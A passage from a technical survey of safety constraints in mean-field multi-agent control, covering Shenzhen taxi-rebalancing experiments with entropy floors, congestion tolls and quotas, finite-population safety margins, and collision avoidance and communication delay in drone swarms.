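The second experiment simulates taxis in Shenzhen, using trip data from 2016. It covers three evening hours in 15-minute steps, on a grid of 625 cells, each about 550 metres wide. After each round of passenger trips, the controller repositions taxis. The reward is highest when the distribution of taxis matches that of demand, but this distribution has only 67% of the maximum entropy. The constraint requires at least 85%, so the controller must send some taxis to quieter areas.

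The learned policy stayed above the floor and matched a policy trained with known dynamics after about 80 episodes, each representing one day. With data from ten taxis a day instead of one, this took about 15 episodes. A policy trained without the floor fell below it. These main results assume an infinite fleet and a controller that knows where all the taxis are.

The Shenzhen experiments did not test the floor or the margin closely, because the barrier kept the fleet far from the limit. The final distribution had 96% of the maximum entropy, and even under policies trained with a floor of 50%, entropy never fell below 85% of the maximum.

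The margin in the proof is also too large to be practical here. Ordering a taxi to drive further changes its position by the same amount, so $L_f$ is at least 1 and $\bar L$ is at least 3. By the twelfth and last step, $\bar L^{11}$ is more than 177,000. With the paper's settings of $\beta=1$ and $L_h=0.1$, no policy could meet the tightened 85% floor at that step unless the model's uncertainty were below about 3 centimetres everywhere. The true $L_h$ is much larger than 0.1. If the map is one unit wide, moving a few taxis to a neighbouring cell that is half as full changes the entropy by about 17 per unit of Wasserstein distance. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method can work in simulation, but they don't show that its guarantee held there.

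### Repositioning 18,000 vehicles

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study that tests the approach on a finite fleet, simulating 18,000 vehicles in Shenzhen from 16:00 to 22:00 in 20-minute steps. The entropy floor now applies only to vehicles available for passengers, and it ignores 154 cells that vehicles do not serve, such as rivers and parks. One version of the method uses a fixed formula to approximate how vehicles and passengers find each other, and another learns this from simulated trips.

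The researchers compared both versions with three baselines: no repositioning, a linear programme that keeps the number of vehicles in each cell constant, and another that adjusts to changing demand. The mean-field methods trained in 25 to 40 minutes. Once trained, they produced orders for the whole fleet in about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, or a fraction of a second on a graphics processor. The linear programmes took 12 to 19 minutes, most of a 20-minute step.

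The baseline without repositioning was strong, with about 70% of vehicles finding passengers and about 65% of cells having at least 90% of their requests met. Neither linear programme improved on this, but they were not especially strong baselines because both assigned the same cost to every repositioning trip, whatever its length. The mean-field policies did better than all three baselines on most measures. In the best case, raising the entropy floor from zero to 50% reduced vehicle use by less than 5%. Performance fell sharply only when the floor was very high.

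The floor also helped when demand changed unexpectedly. The researchers added 1,300 requests within an hour to four cells on the edge of the city, as a concert might. The baselines served 30% to 40% of these passengers, while mean-field policies with a floor served 70% to 85%. A mean-field policy trained without a floor did worst, because it had sent almost no vehicles to those cells. With 5,200 extra requests, every policy served less than half.

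This version leaves out the margin for model error and applies the floor directly to the distribution it predicts. The policy trained with an 85% floor still met that floor in all ten evaluation runs, but again the barrier kept the fleet well above it. Giving the barrier more weight lowered the reward. With a weight of 0.01, the version that learns matching earned an average reward of 0.67 during training, on a scale from 0 to 1, under both a 50% and an 85% floor. With a weight of 1, which the main experiments used, it earned 0.61 under the 50% floor and 0.53 under the 85% floor. Much of the lost reward therefore came from staying further above the floor than necessary.

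Both studies assume that every vehicle follows its orders. Jusup and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for human drivers, who may prefer to wait where demand is highest.

### Why one agent can ignore a shared limit

Agents in mean-field games choose for themselves, and in some of these games each agent must keep its own path within limits. Cannarsa and Capuani (2017), in *Existence and uniqueness for Mean Field Games with state constraints*, study players who must stay inside a bounded region. The boundary complicates the mathematics because the population can lose the nearly smooth structure that the usual equations rely on. Cannarsa, Capuani and Cardaliaguet (2018), in *Mean Field Games with state constraints*, connect equilibria defined through the players' paths to equations that hold at individual points.

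If players control their acceleration instead of their speed, some may be moving towards the boundary too fast to stop in time. *Deterministic mean field games with control on the acceleration and state constraints* (2021) restricts the population's starting positions and speeds in its results.

A limit on crowding is harder to enforce because no single agent affects the crowding. In the earlier two-road example, road A takes $m$ hours if a fraction $m$ of drivers use it, and road B always takes one hour. Suppose a bridge on road A can safely carry only 40% of the drivers. At $m=0.4$, a driver who switches from road B to road A saves 0.6 hours, and $m$ stays at 0.4 because the population is infinite. Every driver on road B has the same incentive, so they all switch and overload the bridge.

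This problem differs in a finite group, where one driver's switch can break the limit. If road A has room for four of ten drivers and four are already on it, a fifth driver switching to it would exceed the limit. A constrained Nash equilibrium does not allow that switch, so four drivers on road A is an equilibrium. In an infinite population, no single switch breaks the limit, so the same rule has no effect.

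Banning everyone from a road when it is overloaded does not produce an equilibrium either. If road A is closed to all drivers whenever more than 40% of them use it, drivers on road B want to switch to A while it is open, but nobody can stay on A once its share exceeds 40%. *First order Mean Field Games with density constraints* (Cardaliaguet, Mészáros and Santambrogio, 2015) describes this contradiction for crowds moving through space. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) gives an example of a congestion game that has no Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

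### Tolls and restricted choices

A toll gives each driver a reason to respect the limit. If the toll on road A is equivalent to 0.6 hours, the road's total cost at $m=0.4$ is one hour, the same as road B's. No driver then gains by switching, and at any other split one road would be cheaper.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They begin with ordinary games in which the penalty for entering a crowded place rises steeply above a maximum density, then make the rise steeper and steeper. In the limit, the crowd never exceeds the maximum density, and players face an extra penalty only in places that are exactly full. This penalty acts like the pressure in an incompressible fluid, which keeps the fluid from being compressed.

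The theorem requires that players dislike crowding and that the initial density be below the limit by a fixed amount. Because players dislike crowding, the equilibrium solves a convex optimisation problem, so a toll can enforce the limit without a duality gap like the one in the two-by-two game. Without that dislike, a toll may not be enough. For example, if road A always took 0.4 hours, a toll of 0.6 would make the two roads equally good at every split, including unsafe ones.

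The right toll also depends on the planner's goal. Su and colleagues combine two charges, one for the delay an agent causes others and one for using scarce capacity. They show that these charges can make the best outcome for the whole population a Nash equilibrium if each agent's benefit and delay enter its payoff separately and total delay is convex in traffic. On road A at $m=0.4$, each extra driver adds 0.4 hours in total to the others' journeys, so 0.4 of the toll is for delay and the remaining 0.2 is for capacity.

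A planner who doesn't know the right toll can find it by trial and error. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes raising tolls on roads with queues until the queues disappear. According to the survey, this requires a way to convert money into time, and roads that can run exactly at capacity without a queue.

The starting toll affects safety. Suppose the planner changes the toll by half the difference between $m$ and 0.4, and drivers settle after each change. If the toll starts at zero, the fraction on road A is 100%, then 70%, 55% and 48%, so the bridge is overloaded throughout. If it starts at one hour, the fraction is 0%, then 20%, 30% and 35%, rising toward the 40% limit without exceeding it, but drivers underuse the road at first.

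Other tolls adjust as drivers learn. In *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025), a toll builds up when drivers use a shared middle route and fades over time. Without the toll, half the drivers take that route. If $k$ is the ratio of the toll's strength to its rate of fading, the equilibrium share on the middle route is $1/(2+k)$, so keeping it to 10% requires $k=8$. Emptying the route would improve the average payoff from −8.5 to −8.

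*Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) instead proposes a toll that charges drivers when congestion on their route is growing and pays them when it is falling. In simulation, the toll made drivers change routes gradually rather than abruptly. But it disappears once traffic settles, so the equilibrium stays the same. The toll could reduce a temporary surge across the bridge, but it could not enforce a 40% limit if the equilibrium exceeds it.

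A planner can also restrict each agent's choices directly. For example, a permit could allow each driver to use road A on only 40% of days, with the days spread evenly across the population. This is a quota like those described earlier, so the limit holds however high a toll drivers would pay. But someone has to enforce the permits, and drivers who badly need the faster road get no more access than those who don't.

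### Learning with a limit on the population

If the planner knows the game, it can compute an equilibrium that respects a limit on crowding. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) does this for a crowd moving between two rooms through a narrow passage. The crowd starts at the maximum permitted density, so it can't squeeze together to get through. Agents don't learn from experience here. Instead, the method solves one optimisation problem for the whole crowd, then makes a final correction to remove small violations of the limit.

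Most recent learning algorithms for mean-field games, including the following three, do not constrain the population's distribution. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves that an algorithm can approach an equilibrium using only a simulator, under conditions that make the error shrink in every round. In *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026), players learn to predict both one another's actions and the resulting distribution. *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (2025) updates the policy, its estimated value and the population together.

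Tolls are one way to combine these algorithms with a limit on crowding. At any fixed toll, the agents play an ordinary mean-field game, so an existing algorithm could find its equilibrium if the game meets that algorithm's conditions. An operator could then measure the crowding and adjust the toll. The existing convergence proofs would cover the learning at each fixed toll, but not the whole process of learning and adjusting the toll. They also would not guarantee that the population stays within its limit while the agents are still learning.

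## From a safe average to safe individuals

The limits in the previous section apply to an infinite population, whose distribution a planner can predict exactly. A real fleet's distribution fluctuates around the prediction, so it can exceed a limit that the plan only just meets. Even when the distribution stays within its limits, two agents can collide. So the plan needs a margin for the fluctuations, and some other protection for individual agents.

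### Feasible for one population, infeasible for another

Suppose 100 robots each choose between two zones by tossing a fair coin. Let $m$ be the fraction in zone A, and suppose the cost is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, with a limit of 0.001. An infinite population splits evenly and has zero cost, but the expected cost for 100 robots is 0.0025, which breaks the limit. If the cost is instead $m(1-m)$ and the limit is 0.249, the infinite population breaks the limit with a cost of 0.25, while 100 robots meet it with an expected cost of 0.2475.

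So neither problem's set of feasible policies contains the other's, which makes their best rewards hard to compare. Mondal and colleagues get around this by tightening the limit. Let $V_N^R(\pi)$ and $V_N^C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward and cost per agent when $N$ agents share the policy $\pi$, and let $V_\infty^R$ and $V_\infty^C$ be the same quantities for an infinite population. Measure cost relative to the limit, so that a policy is feasible if its cost is at most 0. The method assumes that rewards, costs, transitions and policies all respond smoothly to the distribution, and that errors grow slowly enough for discounting to outweigh them, much as in the theorem without constraints. Then, for every policy,

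$$|V_N^R(\pi)-V_\infty^R(\pi)|\le G_R,\qquad |V_N^C(\pi)-V_\infty^C(\pi)|\le G_C.$$

Both errors are of order $(\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|})/\sqrt N$, where $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of individual states and actions. The $\sqrt{|U|}$ term disappears if the distribution of actions affects nothing.

The planner solves the mean-field problem with a limit of $-G_C$ instead of 0. Any solution then costs $N$ agents at most 0, so it is feasible for the real group. By the same reasoning, any policy that costs $N$ agents at most $-2G_C$ is feasible in the tightened mean-field problem. If $V^*(\zeta)$ is the best reward under a limit of $\zeta$, it follows that

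$$V_N^*(-2G_C)-G_R\;\le\;V_\infty^*(-G_C)\;\le\;V_N^*(0)+G_R.$$

The mean-field value thus lies between two $N$-agent values, give or take $G_R$. If some policy meets the original limit with slack $s$, and no reward is larger than $M_R$, Mondal and colleagues conclude that the mean-field value differs from the true optimum $V_N^*(0)$ by at most

$$G_R+\frac{4M_R}{(1-\gamma)\,s}\,G_C.$$

The margin can be far larger than necessary. Suppose each agent has ten states and two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, the cost per step is between 0 and 1, and the limit on the discounted total is 5. The formula for $G_C$ then gives a margin of at least $417/\sqrt N$, so no policy can meet the tightened limit with fewer than about 7,000 agents. The formula gives the same margin even if the agents do not influence one another, although the two expected costs are then equal and no margin is needed.

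Mondal and colleagues tested the approach on a game with this limit and discount factor, in which firms pay 1 each time they try to improve their product. For large $N$, the firms' average spending was close to the infinite population's, and both stayed below the limit. But the theorem does not cover this game. Moving a ninth of the firms from the lowest quality to the highest can change an investing firm's transition probabilities by the same amount, so $L_P$ is at least 1 and errors can grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

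### The optimality claim needs a shared coin

The safety result needs only the bound on costs. The reward result also requires $V_N^*(0)$ and $V_N^*(-2G_C)$ to be close. Mondal and colleagues base this on Paternain and colleagues' proof that the best reward is a concave function of the cost limit. But that proof covers a single agent and relies on using one coin flip to choose between whole policies.

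Without such a coin, a small tightening of the limit can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose robots choose once between the left and right sides of an aisle, and a fraction $m$ goes right. The reward is $m$ and the cost is $m(1-m)+0.1m$, where the first term comes from mixed traffic and the second from extra risk on the right. With a cost limit of 0.1, the only safe fractions are 10% or less and exactly 100%. All $N$ robots can go right, for a reward of 1 at a cost of exactly 0.1. Any tightening rules this out, so under the mean-field solution fewer than 10% go right, and the reward falls by more than 0.9 however many robots there are.

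This one-step game satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the claim about reward cannot be right as stated. Giving the robots a shared coin flip fixes the claim. If they use it to all go left with probability $10G_C$ and otherwise all go right, they meet the tightened limit and lose only $10G_C$ in reward. If they face the choice repeatedly and $\gamma$ is at least ½, they can use a common clock in place of the coin.

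### Learning under the tighter limit

Mondal and colleagues find the policy with a primal-dual algorithm that tracks one representative agent and the population's distribution. The algorithm improves the policy by natural policy gradient, which accounts for how much each parameter changes the action probabilities, and then adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. The researchers now tighten the limit by $2G_C$ to leave room for errors in learning.

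The algorithm needs on the order of $e^{-6}$ samples for a target error of $e=(\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|})/\sqrt N$. This target shrinks as the population grows, so ten times as many agents require a thousand times as many samples. The safety guarantee covers only the average cost of all the policies computed during training, so the final policy may exceed the limit.

Another problem is that the policy update scores an action by what one agent would gain from it while everyone else keeps to the current policy. In the earlier two-road example, with reward equal to minus the travel time, road A's advantage over the current policy is $(1-m)^2$. This is positive whenever $m$ is below 1, so the update keeps moving drivers to road A, toward the equilibrium at $m=1$ instead of the planner's optimum at $m=\tfrac12$.

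### How much margin a finite group needs

Limiting expected cost does not control how often the group exceeds a limit that applies at every step. Suppose at most 10% of robots may occupy a zone, and the plan places each robot there independently with probability 10%. A group of 100 robots then exceeds the limit in 42% of steps and a group of 10,000 in 49%, although the larger group exceeds it by a smaller share of its robots.

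The planner therefore has to aim lower:

| Robots | Target for a 1% risk per step | Target for a 1% risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.93% | 9.89% |

The difference between the columns matters because small risks accumulate. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent steps is about 63%. With 100 robots, the stricter target leaves almost three quarters of the zone's capacity unused on average, but with a million robots the unused share is negligible.

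These margins apply when robots choose separately. A controller that names ten of 100 robots to enter the zone can use the zone's full capacity without ever exceeding the limit. The margins also assume that the robots' errors are independent, so they do not cover shared shocks such as the power cut described earlier.

Daudin (2023), in *Mean-field limit for stochastic control problems under state constraint*, studies agents that each have their own random noise, under constraints that treat all agents alike and must hold with certainty. Daudin proves that the best achievable value for $N$ agents converges to the value of a mean-field control problem as $N$ grows. Strict constraints are thus compatible with a mean-field approximation, although convergence alone is not enough to work out what margin 100 robots need.

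### Collisions that a density does not show

Suppose 1,000 drones spread uniformly and independently over a million cells. Their planned distribution has the highest possible entropy, so it satisfies any achievable entropy floor. But there are 499,500 pairs of drones, and each pair shares a cell with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one pair shares a cell is about 39%.

More drones make this worse. Ten thousand drones over ten million cells have the same density, but the chance that at least two share a cell is above 99%. To keep the risk constant, the number of cells has to grow with the square of the number of drones. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, by Jusup and colleagues, suggests entropy limits to prevent overcrowding in drone swarms, but its stated aim is to protect the system as a whole, not each agent.

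A limit can target close encounters directly. Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, use

$$\iint \mathbf 1\{\|x-y\|\le d\}\,\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,dx\,dy\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is the swarm's density and $d$ the minimum distance. They show that this is equivalent to a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ that two agents drawn at random from $\rho$ are too close. A cap on the density everywhere is enough to ensure it. But the guarantee is for one random pair. In the drone example $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and the swarm still has a 39% chance of a conflict. The simplest way to keep the whole swarm's risk below 1% is to require $\varepsilon$ to be at most about 0.00000002.

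*Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Nurbekyan and Wu Fung, 2026) limits a similar average measure of crowding. It extends barrier functions for populations to vehicles that steer by accelerating, where a control changes the safety margin's second derivative before it changes the margin itself. The theorem assumes that a suitable control exists at every moment, and the paper illustrates the method with 100 simulated agents. It also distinguishes limits on a population average from limits on the density at every point, though even a limit at every point does not keep two particular drones apart.

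Such filters are appealing because their computation need not grow with the number of agents. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such filter as still under development. *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026) reports an experiment with several robots and noisy positions, in which a sparse swarm met its safety limits much more easily than a densely packed one.

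### Who bears the average cost

An average cost of 0.01 can mean that every agent has a cost of 0.01, or that 1% of agents have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. Mondal and colleagues' constraint treats these cases alike. With 10,000 robots, the second case could mean that 100 are damaged.

If the damage depends on where a robot is, a planner can limit the share of robots in dangerous places, but that doesn't determine which robots go there. Suppose a steep route causes wear, and 1% of the fleet works on it each day. If the robots take turns, each spends one day in 100 on the route, but if the operator always sends the same robots, 1% of the fleet takes all the wear. The distribution of positions is the same every day in both cases.

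One fix is to include each robot's past wear in its state. The distribution then shows how many robots are heavily worn, and the planner can limit that number. But tracking ten levels of wear multiplies the number of states by ten. Where the $\sqrt{|X|}$ term dominates, the bound requires about ten times as many robots for the same accuracy.

The problems described so far respond differently to a larger population:

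| Failure | Effect of adding agents | Can a limit on the distribution address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowding in a zone | The excess shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ | Yes, with a margin |
| A shock that moves many agents at once | No improvement | Yes, if the planner allows for the shock |
| A collision between some pair | More likely at the same density | It can limit the risk for a random pair |
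| The same agents always bearing the cost | No improvement | Only if the state records past costs or the agent's type |

### Separate limits for subgroups

A fleet-wide average can also hide damage concentrated in one group. If all the damaged robots belong to a model that makes up 5% of the fleet, a fleet average of 0.01 means an average of 0.2 for that model. If the state includes each robot's model, as in the mixed fleets described earlier, a planner can set a separate limit for each model.

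Smaller groups need larger margins. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots has 100 models, with 100 robots each, and at most 10% of each model may be in the zone. The target for each model is 4.9%, compared with 9.3% for a single limit on the whole fleet. Even with this lower target, if the models' risks are independent, the chance that at least one model exceeds its limit in a given step is about 63%.

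The 2025 taxi study by Jusup and colleagues shows why the choice of measure matters too. It counts a cell as accessible if at least one vehicle is available there. Policies trained with an entropy floor kept accessibility high by this measure even during the largest surge in demand, when they served fewer than half of the passengers. Jusup and colleagues say the measure can mislead for this reason, and they leave finer local constraints to future work.

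### Local collision avoidance under a mean-field plan

Designers can keep particular pairs of agents apart by using the mean-field plan to set where agents should go and giving each agent a local rule for avoiding its neighbours. *SwarmDiff* (2025) plans a density for the whole swarm and then has the robots coordinate their individual paths. It assumes that the robots are identical and fully observed. *Navigating Robot Swarm Through a Virtual Tube with Flow-Adaptive Distribution Control* (2025) combines density control with collision avoidance in a narrow passage and supports this with proofs, simulations and experiments.

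The local rule changes how agents move, so the population may no longer follow the planned distribution. Cui, Li and colleagues (2022) bound this effect in *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control*. They assume a rule that separates $N$ drones of radius $r$ by moving each one at most $4Nr$ from its target. For the plan to remain nearly optimal as the swarm grows, $Nr$ has to shrink to zero, so the radius must fall faster than $1/N$. Real drones stay the same size however many are in the swarm. With 1,000 drones of radius 5 centimetres, the rule could move each drone up to 200 metres. This limit assumes the worst case, with all the drones in a line, and much smaller movements may be enough when they can spread out in a plane.

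In simulation, Cui and colleagues gave each drone a pull towards its target and a push away from nearby drones. With a weak push, performance approached the mean-field prediction as the swarm grew. A strong push kept drones further apart but reduced performance in large swarms. The researchers also flew ten small quadcopters, which followed a moving formation without colliding. The quadcopters needed no central controller during flight, but each had to broadcast its position to the others so that they could avoid collisions.

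This communication becomes harder as the swarm grows. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates 25 to 100 drones that share one radio channel. A mean-field game, solved in advance, gives a direction of travel for every position. Each drone then adjusts its velocity with a barrier-function filter designed to keep it at least 0.7 metres from its nearest neighbours. Two drones collide at 0.3 metres, which leaves a 0.4-metre margin for error.

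The drones take turns to transmit. If each turn lasts 5 milliseconds, a drone among 100 may rely on positions that are half a second old. The filter can tolerate information of age

$$\frac{0.4\text{ m}}{\text{relative speed}},$$

which is half a second at 0.8 metres per second but only 25 milliseconds if two drones approach head-on at their top speed of 8 metres per second each.

Without delay, no drones collided, even in swarms of 100. With delay, collisions began once a full round of transmissions took longer than 125 to 175 milliseconds, with lower thresholds for larger swarms. When measurement errors persisted for a whole round, the threshold for 100 drones fell to 75 to 100 milliseconds. If each drone's turn to transmit takes 5 milliseconds, a round for 50 drones takes 250 milliseconds, which exceeds all of these thresholds. Delay affected the plan much less, because the plan uses neighbours'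 positions only to estimate local crowding, and averaging reduces the effect of old information. The rate at which drones reached their goal fell by at most a tenth.

Widening the safety distance made collisions more frequent in a simulated bottleneck. The gate was 2.31 metres wide, and the researchers tried safety distances of up to 1.3 metres. When agents are so crowded that no movement satisfies every distance limit, the filter relaxes the limits just enough to allow one. A wider distance probably makes the filter do this more often.

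Predicting neighbours' current positions worked better. A simple prediction from each neighbour's recent velocity let the swarm tolerate rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long, and a small neural network increased this to about 2.3 times. The network lost its advantage when measurement errors persisted for a whole round. Neither gain is enough for 100 drones at 5 milliseconds per turn. Prediction helped mainly in the filter rather than the plan. When rounds were short enough to be safe without prediction, prediction errors caused additional collisions. The simulated drones move in two dimensions and can change velocity instantly, so the results do not include the extra distance that real drones need to stop.
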